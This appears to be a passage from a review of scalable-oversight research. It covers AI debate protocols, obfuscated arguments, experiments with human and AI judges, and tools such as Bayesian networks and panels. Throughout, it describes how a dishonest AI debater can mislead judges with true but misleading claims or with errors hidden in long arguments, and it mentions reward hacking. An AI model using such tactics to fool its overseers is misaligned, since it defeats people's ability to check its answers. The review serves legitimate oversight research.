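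Alice can sometimes repair such a link by adding intermediate claims. Suppose age and kidney function matter only because they determine how fast the patient clears the drug, and the other medication matters only because it slows clearance. Alice can work out a clearance rate from the first two facts and adjust it for the third. She can then use the adjusted rate and the patient's weight to calculate how much of the drug will be in the blood, and compare this with what the patient's liver can tolerate. Each step relates three variables, and Bob can challenge any of them. Halford and colleagues think people usually need a teacher to do this kind of planning, which Alice has done here.

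This works because a few quantities summarize everything that matters about the five facts. If every combination of facts had its own safe dose for its own reasons, Alice could still write the rule as a series of two-input steps, as a computer circuit does. But the intermediate results would mean nothing to a doctor, who could check each calculation without knowing whether the series was the right one.

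Bob can also attack a link with a counterexample. A link holds only if the claim is true whenever the subclaims are, so one case where the subclaims are true and the claim is false refutes it. A single case is easier to judge because its facts are fixed, but the judge has to know the right verdict in that case, which is what the debaters disagree about in the dose example.

Irving and colleagues recognised this difficulty and suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general.

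*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports the same problem in debates where both the debaters and the judges were human. A dishonest debater could make claims that were all correct but had a misleading implication. The honest debater had to choose one claim to dispute, and none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which overall answer was better given everything said in that round, so the honest debater could dispute the implication directly. The judge then has to assess how the claims interact, and the added question doesn't make that any easier.

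Unfamiliar vocabulary may be less of an obstacle. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics. The free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who knows some mathematics but no category theory can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and wonder whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. They also worry about debates of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge is still powerful, but people may make more mistakes when judging this way.

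### When a few fact checks make things worse

A judge who correctly confirms one small claim can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A small 2026 experiment shows this with AI judges. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions, each of which required combining several facts about one of three invented worlds. The debaters had a full description of the world, but the judge could only ask another model whether the description supported a particular assertion.

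When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B and could ask no questions, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of 318 debates. It won 8.8% when the judge could ask one question, 9.4% with two, and 5.3% with five. With twenty questions, the judge made no mistakes, though in only 39 debates. With a smaller judge, the dishonest debater won 18.6% of debates when the judge could ask no questions and 26.1% when it could ask two.

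In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and wrongly concluded that this debater had the better case. It verified the statement but ignored whether it supported the debater's case. The larger judge more often checked a statement by the honest debater that was broadly true but slightly overstated, and trusted that debater less when the answer was "no". For example, it asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute", when the text said only that it had been paid.

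These models are weak by current standards, and human judges may behave differently, but the experiment gives designers a reason to test a fact-checking tool before assuming it helps. It also suggests that a judge who checks a claim should have to say what the debate's outcome would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

### Errors that neither side can find

Debate can fail even when every link in an argument is small. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

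Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them. A dishonest debater can say that it has none, on the grounds that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing where the factors are. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the honest debater faces the same problem.

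In the tree with 243 small claims, an honest debater who can only guess would need 727 debates for a 95% chance of exposing a single false claim, so checking all 243 would be quicker. Barnes and Christiano likewise argue that with a budget big enough to check that many steps, both debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and have someone check them for flaws.

The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long and fragile, since honest arguments can be too. Barnes and Christiano built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. For comparison, they also drew honest arguments as trees, which had around 30 parts with less than half the tree filled in. At the bottom of a tree, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. In both kinds of argument,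 one debater says there is probably no error, the other says there probably is one somewhere, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

A designer can make each ruling easier by replacing one five-premise link in an argument with four two-premise links, but the longer argument has more places where an error can go unnoticed.

### Protocols that make errors harder to hide

Barnes and Christiano had already tried cross-examination, which stops debaters from changing their story. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about the branch the debate took. A dishonest debater who is vague must either commit to the details early or risk contradicting itself. In theory, cross-examination extends debate to problems harder than those in PSPACE, but only for debaters with unlimited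 computing power. It doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, because a debater can be consistent about an error that nobody can find.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) instead requires the full argument to be written out in a form that people could check, so no error can be in an unstated step. Its example is an AI system that drafts a legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the contract is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But writing out a very large argument may be impractical, and the method works only if a humanly checkable argument exists.

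Prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), is designed to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. A person judges only the last small claim. Along the way, Alice earns rewards only for correctly identifying errors in Bob's probabilities.

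Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of the 243 small claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each claim a 242/243 chance of being true. Alice will almost certainly pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by less than half a percentage point, so she earns almost nothing.

But Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument in the same way. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable at a given step if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

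Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 published studies support it. If Alice says 66 do, at least 17 of those must be flawed for her conclusion to be false. A study picked at random from the 66 would then have about a one in four chance of being flawed, so ρ is about 4. If she says only 50 do, a single flawed study would overturn her conclusion, and ρ is 50. When every subclaim is necessary, ρ equals the number of subclaims. In the earlier tree, ρ is therefore 3 at each link, and 3⁵ is 243, so stability gives no advantage over checking every small claim.

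A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The protocol's guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Each extra subclaim at a link multiplies the computation Bob needs by about eight, so a vote among 99 studies is infeasible unless Alice groups them.

Li and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, removed some of these limits in October 2026. In their protocol, Alice states which subclaims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, so he doesn't need to know which are false. If an argument has two levels, like the 66-to-33 vote, each debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing a false conclusion, so 47 debates give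 a 95% chance of catching it. Checking the whole argument would mean judging 9,801 small claims.

They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judges only by asking them questions. So the obfuscation problem remains for fragile arguments unless researchers can assume more about how people judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single AI system instead of two debaters, but Li and colleagues note that one of its main results also needs a kind of robustness to small errors.

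A stable link isn't necessarily easy to judge, or vice versa, so a designer has to check both properties. Under Rule 2, where an even number of facts must hold, the judge only has to count how many hold, but changing any one of the four facts reverses the verdict. The case that suits debate best, a lopsided vote among many independent studies, is easy to judge because the studies barely interact.

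UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may restate the question before presenting evidence, and a mistake in the restatement ruins everything that follows. UK AISI hopes that such mistakes do less damage when they are accidental than when they are deliberate, but has not yet proved this. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

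Experiments have not settled how serious the problem is in practice. Irving says follow-ups to the original paper have been too underpowered to detect it. The first full attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate failed, and the researchers blamed a mismatch between the theory's guarantees and the way such models learn, not just a lack of scale.

### Whether important arguments have small enough links

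Barnes and Christiano find it plausible that people could follow the arguments for a substantial proportion of an AI model's knowledge one step at a time, even when the whole argument is enormous. The prover-estimator debate paper suggests that debaters could prove precise mathematical claims in Lean, where one wrong step invalidates the proof, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It describes the idea that all relevant problems fall into one of these two groups as an optimistic hope.

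Barnes and Christiano also give the best reason for doubt. Experts can be justifiably 90% sure of something far more often than they can write down an argument for it that a layperson could check. Having seen thousands of patients, an experienced nurse may rightly sense that one is about to get worse without following any chain of reasoning. An AI model trained on vast amounts of data could be in the same position. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, an online critique, goes further and suggests that some concepts may be too hard for people to understand however they are broken down.

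When considerations interact, how much debate narrows the judge's task depends largely on whether people already understand the intermediate quantities that keep the links in the argument small, as doctors understand the rate at which a body clears a drug. An AI system's argument may depend on a quantity that people have no name for, in which case the judge has to learn a new concept during the debate and decide whether it leaves anything out.

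Some arguments may still be too complex for any judge, as Bowman suggested. In the same talk, Bowman proposed that a method should be reliable on the questions it does answer, even if it leaves others unanswered. Irving and colleagues similarly want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and successfully argues that this is so.

Judges may not notice when a link is too complex for them and may rule on it with confidence, so it would be safer to put the limit in the rules. Li and colleagues already make a debater lose for proposing a breakdown that is too hard to verify. For human judges, a designer could let either side object that a link relates more than three interacting considerations to its conclusion. The other side would then have to split the link or withdraw the claim. Someone would have to rule on these objections, since a dishonest debater could use them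 to block sound arguments, and the rule would need testing. The rule would also leave some true conclusions without a verdict. If the safe dose depends on five facts in a way that can't be simplified, a debate can't establish it, and the overseer needs a trial or a reliable dosing table instead.

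## How accurately human judges decide AI debates

A debate can reduce a long argument to one small question, but the judge still has to answer that question correctly. In the experiments that found a benefit from debate, people chose between two answers and were right about 58% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that range seems to come from differences in what made the questions hard, but none of the researchers made them hard by adding interacting considerations.

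### Judges with opinions of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges in the United States who already held beliefs about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

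Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In the debate sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In the consultancy sessions, one copy argued for a side picked at random. A session took about 11 minutes. Rahman and colleagues analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

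| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its ten-point advantage over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream judges, whom consultants often talked out of correct answers. Among the sceptical judges, the advantage was under five points and not statistically significant.

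The consultancy average combines two very different results. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown implies that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, but in only 37% when it argued against it. If a consultant argues for the truth a fraction p of the time, and judges respond to it in the same way throughout, their accuracy is roughly 0.37 + 0.47p. This equals debate's 70% when p is about 0.7, so debate beat a consultant that was right half the time but would only have tied with one that was right about 70% of the time.

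A designer who knows how often an AI system is right on a type of question can use the same arithmetic to decide whether a second debater is worth adding. The estimate becomes unreliable if developers train the system on judges' approval. Wen and colleagues found that such training can make a system's wrong answers more convincing.

Debate also improved the judges' sense of when they were right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where they would have scored better by always saying 50%. Even after debate, the judges were overconfident, most of all when they said they were more than 80% sure.

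The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate has an advantage of 4 to 10 points over consultancy across the two subjects.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) was a larger study with less encouraging overall results. It tested 507 people, each of whom judged one question about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that US policy in the 1970s restrained an existing supersonic market or that it only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

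Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a significant gain, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. But the debate judges started below chance. They would have reached 50% by guessing at random, so about half of their gain needn't reflect any ability to tell the better argument from the worse one. The result does show that debate can weaken a false belief, which matters for overseers who start with one.

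Judges were right more often when they were confident. Carro and colleagues found that, among judges who had read a debate, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An overseer could therefore act on the confident verdicts and pass the rest to someone else, though only 28% of verdicts were that confident. The programmers who checked AI-written code in *Looks Fine to Me* gave no such signal of when they were right.

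Both groups used free-form debate, in which the debaters say what they like within a limit on turns or words and the judge rules on the whole exchange. The debaters may narrow the dispute to one small claim, but the rules don't require it. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### From no effect to a large one

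The earlier human studies all used hard questions about long stories. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two in 2022, beginning with *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) later reported positive results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

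| Study | Who argued | What the judges had to go on | Result for human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (two studies) | skilled people, for one or two turns | the arguments, with pointers to key quotes, and too little time to read the story | no significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues | competitive human debaters | the debate and quotes from the story, but not the story | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
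| Khan and colleagues | AI models made more persuasive | the debate and verified quotes, but not the story | 88% with debate, 60% unaided |

Unlike the judges in the first row, those in the other two could not see the story at all, so a quote from a debater might be the only evidence they had. Judges in the 2023 study also decided when to end the debate, whereas Parrish's judges got a fixed one or two turns.

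The comparison also changed. Parrish and colleagues compared people who were given arguments with people who weren't, while Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the baseline for debate. Consultancy is easier to beat, because a consultant that is wrong half the time can leave judges worse off than no help, as it did with Rahman's mainstream judges. That can't be the whole explanation, because Khan's judges also did far better than people with no help.

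The quality of the debaters also mattered. For the 2023 study, the researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 replaced them, debate no longer helped, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the group "basically got the models to be good enough at debating" for results to appear. Human judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, the opposite of what a critic of debate would expect.

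The 2023 result is not very secure by itself. The experiment tested debate and consultancy, each with human and AI arguers, and the only significant difference was between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04). Michael (2024) also cautioned in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the experiment covered only one domain.

### What AI judges show about the mechanism

Experiments with AI models as judges are cheap, so they cover more kinds of question. They help explain when a debate is useful to a judge, but they don't measure how accurate people would be.

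*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with asking the judge to answer alone. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat direct answering when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On other questions, including mathematics and logic, the results were mixed.

Separate experiments with AI judges compared the two situations. When only the debaters could read the story, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. On school mathematics problems, where the debaters were better at reasoning but had no secret information, judges did not show this trend, and they often did no better with debate than when they answered alone.

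Carro and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why their AI judges mostly gained little from debate. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing answer. Gemma-3-4B, a small model and one of their weakest judges, was right 72% of the time before the debates and 48% after. It could evidently answer many of the questions without being able to follow an argument about them.

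In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied tasks where the answer is a piece of reasoning that a computer can check. One model proposes an answer to a coding, logic or mathematics problem, a second model agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own answer without an independent critic.

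The critic helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability and the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. These findings fit a simple account in which the critic points to a suspected mistake and the judge checks it. Once the judge knows where to look, more argument adds little. A judge too weak to check the suspected mistake has to take the critic's word for it, without being able to tell whether the critic is right.

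The critic in this experiment was free to agree with the proposer, so the results provide little evidence of how well judges handle a debater determined to deceive them.

Further rounds of debate can help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Letting the first debater reply to its critic helped a weakened judge more than a standard one. With the reply, the weakened judge came close to the accuracy that training with the standard judge achieved without it. But the replies also filled up with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. A human judge might get both useful rebuttals and this aggressive presentation.

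### When the advisers settle it themselves

Some researchers have concluded that weak judges shouldn't referee at all. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models look for the exact point where they disagreed, examine the evidence, and change their answers if the other model's case seemed better. The judges were again weaker AI models.

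The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the two advisers initially gave different answers, exactly one of which was right. On average the judge was right 19.6% of the time unaided, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading two independent opinions, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

Averaged over all the conditions, these judges got no useful help from the debates in deciding which adviser to believe, since tossing a coin between the two answers would have been right half the time. Their accuracy varied widely, from 33% on one set of questions to 69% on another.

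The judge contributed less to the 62.1% accuracy than it may seem. The advisers agreed on 607 questions, and one of the judges adopted their answer on 605 of them, so its accuracy was almost exactly that of the advisers as a pair. The better adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time alone, so a judge who knew which adviser that was could have done slightly better on average by skipping the discussion and using that adviser's own answer.

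Disagreement resolution may be a sensible way to get good answers from honest models, and Jiang and colleagues say they assume the advisers are generally reliable. It is much weaker as oversight, because when both advisers converge on a wrong answer, the judge has no opposing case to consider. Its advantage also disappeared with stronger judges, who did about three points better with debate.

### What the judges had to combine

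None of these researchers counted the considerations a judge had to relate to one another, but their tasks fall into three kinds that differ enough to allow rough estimates.

Answering the story questions depends mainly on finding a quotation in a hidden text. Suppose the question is whether a captain left the ship out of fear or on orders. One debater says fear, and the other quotes the line in which an admiral orders the captain off. The judge has to decide which answer the quote supports. If the first debater replies with a quote about the captain's trembling hands, the judge has to compare the two quotes. The hardest step is then ternary, since it relates two quotes and a verdict. Some questions about a whole story presumably require more, but the format rewards debaters who can find a line that settles the question.

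Weighing a factual claim takes more steps. A judge in Rahman's study might hear about three papers on masks, two on one side and one on the other. How much a paper should count depends on both what it found and how reliable it is, and these interact because a striking result from a bad experiment deserves little weight. But the judge can consider one paper at a time and keep a running impression of which side is ahead. More papers therefore mean more work, but the hardest step still involves about three variables. Carro and colleagues similarly describe their own task as "structurally simple" because its difficulty comes from unfamiliar content rather than multi-step reasoning.

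The third kind is following a multi-step derivation, such as a calculation, a proof or the execution of a program. The problems in Elasky and colleagues' experiments are of this kind, as are many of the expert-level questions in Jiang's. Even these test interaction imperfectly, because a program can run for a thousand steps that each relate only two or three values. Almost all the results for this kind come from AI judges.

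Judges' success with hidden stories is therefore weak evidence that they can assess conclusions that rest on many interacting factors. Khan's judges lacked information that a debater could supply, and they would hardly have needed the debate if they had been given the story and twenty minutes to read it. The people who were reduced to guessing by the graphs about cakes had a different problem, because they already had all the facts.

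*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in the 2023 human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent fixes that by quoting what the consultant left out. In the case of the 25 mg overdose for the patient with all three problems, though, both debaters can accurately quote the patient's records and the effect of each problem on the dose. They disagree about the three problems' combined effect, and there may be no passage about that for either of them to quote.

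### Whether a good debater can make every task easy

A defender of debate can reply that this sorting treats the tasks as fixed, when a good debater changes the task. A judge doesn't need to follow a thousand steps of a program if the critic can name one input on which it fails. The judge can run the program on that input and check the output, which is about as demanding as reading a quote. Bowman describes debaters who back their factual claims with evidence like this, such as links to scientific papers or code that a person can run.

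The reply is supported by the large share of the benefit that came from the critic's first message, as one would expect if a critic can turn a long derivation into one thing to check. A critic can sometimes do this for interacting considerations too. If a reliable dosing table has a row for patients with all three problems, Bob only has to point to that row, and the judge can compare the recommended 25 mg with the 10 mg limit.

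It depends, however, on there being a short piece of evidence that settles the question. A claim that something always works can be settled this way, because one counterexample refutes it. But many of the judgements overseers make are about what is right on balance, such as whether a treatment plan suits a patient or whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe. A single fact seldom refutes these. The debater also has to be able to find the evidence, which is not guaranteed when an error is hidden in a long argument.

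The judge also has to see why the evidence settles the matter. Someone who doesn't know that the second drug changes the effect of poor kidneys may compare Bob's row in the table with Alice's row for patients with poor kidneys alone and conclude that the sources conflict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Irving and Amanda Askell's 2019 argument that debate will amplify judges' abilities only once they are above some minimum. Elasky's results with AI judges agree with this, and the near-chance average in Jiang's debates may show what happens below that minimum. Jiang's debaters could point to a decisive step whenever they found one, but nobody had trained them to debate, and the judges were small models, so their failure doesn't rule out success with better debaters and capable human judges.

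*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment by New York University researchers meant to test whether AI debaters could reduce a program to something a novice can check. Judges with no programming experience had to say which of two outputs a given function would produce, with AI models arguing for each output or for only one. The researchers dropped the project in that form after two pilots, chiefly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Carro and colleagues found the same tendency in 2026 and addressed it by requiring each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned side. A new code experiment could use that rule and also vary how many of a function's inputs interact.

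## What diagrams, panels and AI assistants add

Splitting, summarising and debate all change the question an overseer has to answer. An overseer can also keep the original question and get help from a diagram or calculating tool, a panel of other people, or an AI assistant. Notes and diagrams mainly reduce how much the overseer has to hold in mind, while a tool that combines the facts reduces how much they have to work out. Panels and AI assistants often supply missing knowledge. If an overseer has all the facts but can't fit them together, only help with combining them will do much good.

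### Showing the facts and combining them

A display alone may achieve little. Every bar in the graphs about cakes stayed in view, yet experienced readers could still only guess. A diagram can help people see how to work through a problem in steps, as the child's coloured blocks did, but a picture of five factors doesn't show how to combine them.

A Bayesian network is a diagram that software uses to combine considerations. Arrows join the variables, and each arrow means that one variable directly affects the probability of another. Each variable has a table of its probabilities, with a row for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The user enters what they have observed, and the software recalculates the probabilities of the other variables.

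*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a delayed journey. There is a 40% chance of traffic and an 80% chance of rain. Traffic alone causes a delay 90% of the time and rain alone 60% of the time, and nothing else causes delays. If the two causes act independently, both together cause a delay 96% of the time. When someone arrives late, the probability that there was traffic rises from 40% to 57%. If it rained, the probability drops to 52%, because the rain may explain the delay. If it was dry, there must have been traffic. So how much a delay raises the probability of traffic depends on whether it rained. People find this kind of interaction hard to reason about, but the software handles it as easily as any other.

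*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) compares such a network to a calculator. The network computes what follows from the user's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

### Trials of the BARD system

BARD is a program that takes beginners through building a Bayesian network step by step, alone or in a group. Researchers in Australia and Britain developed it for intelligence analysts, with funding from the US government.

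Cruz and colleagues tested a single-user version of BARD on 59 people, who had two and a half hours for each of three invented problems. One problem had the same pattern as the traffic and the rain, and another involved pieces of evidence that were not independent. *BARD* (2020), which describes the system, reports that a network of just seven yes/no variables was enough to solve them. On the questions stated directly in the problems, people with BARD got 48% of the marks, while people with general advice on probability and a blank document got 20%.

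That is a large difference, but the BARD group also had three and a half hours of training, compared with one and a half for the other group. People with the tool still earned less than half the marks.

Korb and colleagues then ran a five-week trial that began with 25 teams using BARD and 58 individuals without it. About half the participants dropped out. The teams got 41% of the available points and the individuals got 17%. *BARD* acknowledges that this design can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of working in a team. The trial of the single-user version is therefore better evidence for the tool, even though its result is less dramatic.

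After the first problem, the researchers offered the individuals sessions on pen-and-paper methods, including a way of drawing the possible sequences of events. These methods could in principle solve every problem exactly. Most of the individuals still scored poorly, so paper and a sound method were evidently not enough for them to get the calculation right.

Korb and colleagues expected the teams' lead to grow when the second part of a problem added more variables and links between them. The lead grew from 24% to 44% of the available marks in one problem, but only from 13% to 15% in the other. The trials therefore show that a network can help with interacting evidence, but not that it helps more as the number of interacting considerations rises.

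### What the judge must still get right

The problems in these trials stated all the probabilities, so participants only had to combine them. An overseer usually has to supply the numbers too. In the dose example, that means filling in a row for each of the eight kinds of patient. Each row is easier to judge than the whole pattern because it concerns only one kind of patient. But an overseer who works out the last row from the effects of pairs will enter the wrong limit, and the software will then approve the 25 mg overdose even though its arithmetic is correct.

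A missing link does similar damage. If two safety tests share a weakness and the network has no arrow between them, the software will count the second result as independent evidence. This is the same mistake as counting the ten research papers separately when they might all rest on one false assumption. An overseer who doesn't know about the shared weakness has no reason to draw the arrow.

*BARD* describes checks in which a user enters cases with known answers, or changes the evidence to see whether the conclusion moves by a sensible amount, which sometimes exposes a missing link. These checks depend on somebody having a fairly good idea of what the answer should be. An overseer facing an unfamiliar argument may find it more useful to compare networks with other people who have drawn their own.

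### Counting votes

In the simplest panel, judges give independent verdicts and the majority decides. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 73% of the time.

On other items, the judges share a simplification that points to the wrong answer. If each judge is right only 45% of the time on these items, the majority of nine is right about 38% of the time, which is worse than one judge. With 99 judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time on the first kind of item and 16% on the second. Even 45% is rather optimistic, since judges who all reason from pairs would unanimously approve the 25 mg overdose.

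If one item in five is misleading, moving from a single judge to a panel of nine raises overall accuracy from 57% to 66% but lowers accuracy on the misleading items. The average can hide that drop, which is another reason to score misleading items separately.

Real raters do share mistakes. In an experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among an average of 5.5 raters was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that some sentences misled many raters at once. However, the task mostly involved finding evidence, so we can learn little from it about interacting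 considerations in particular.

### Letting the panel talk

Discussion, unlike voting, can let panel members combine information that only some of them have. Educational psychologists call the pooled capacity of a group its collective working memory. In a 2009 experiment, Femke Kirschner, Fred Paas and Paul Kirschner had 70 secondary-school students learn about heredity from complex problems, either alone or in groups of three. Relative to the mental effort they reported, students who had learned in groups later did better on new kinds of problem, while those who had learned alone did better at remembering the material. The researchers suggested that sharing the mental work left group members more capacity to relate the facts to one another. The experiment measured learning, so its results may not apply to a panel of overseers that has to reach a verdict.

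In 2006, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues tested groups on a code-breaking puzzle. Ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9, and people worked out which was which by proposing sums and getting the answers in letters. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of people working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two. A member who saw that a guess contradicted an earlier answer could prove it to the others, which is often impossible when people judge what is right on balance.

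Groups do much worse when each member starts with different facts. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four choose among candidates for student president. They divided the facts among the members so that the best candidate looked best only to a group that combined them all. Most of these groups chose someone else, because members talked mainly about what they all already knew. A 2012 review of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with facts divided this way were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

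This is a reason not to give one panel member the patient's weight, another the kidney results and a third the list of drugs. Even if they share everything, somebody still has to combine it. The group processes the information better than one person would only if a member sees the interaction and can show it to the others, or if they work through the combinations together on paper. It seems better to give everyone the whole case and ask each member to look for a different kind of problem.

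The Delphi method is a more orderly way to exchange views. Members first answer alone, then see one another's answers anonymously and revise their own. In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues tested it on the structure of Bayesian networks, which software can't supply. People chose variables and links for two problems, looked at six other people's networks, rated them and revised their own. The revised networks were better than the originals on average, and the top-rated ones were better still. So people could recognise a good structure more reliably than they could produce one. According to Korb and colleagues, the researchers had selected the six networks from earlier participants' work, so this was not a live group. Participants also picked their variables from a list, which an overseer with a new case won't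 have.

Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, propose that panel members exchange their reasoning as well as their answers. If one member answers "unsafe" and explains that the second drug is far more dangerous when both other problems are present, the others can check that interaction instead of simply outvoting the answer.

### Consulting the model

An overseer can also ask the AI system about its own answer. In open consultation, the model argues for the answer it selects as correct, which makes this method harder to outperform than consulting a model that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

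*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which people judged questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people questioned an early OpenAI model whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Those who only talked to it were right 69% of the time. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, still less often than the model, but they did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong.

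The second experiment gave people more time and better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer from a later model, GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten people who never saw the model's answers also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored everyone in the main experiment.

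Research made people more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong. They may have confirmed one claim and then trusted the whole answer, much as a true but irrelevant statement persuaded the AI judge described earlier. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped. The published version of *Confirmation bias* stresses that these results cover only simple kinds of assistance and provide little evidence about scalable oversight as a whole.

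It also reanalyses an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On general knowledge questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right. They may have answered what they knew and left the rest to the model. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it involves little checking of the model's reasoning.

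### Dividing the cases

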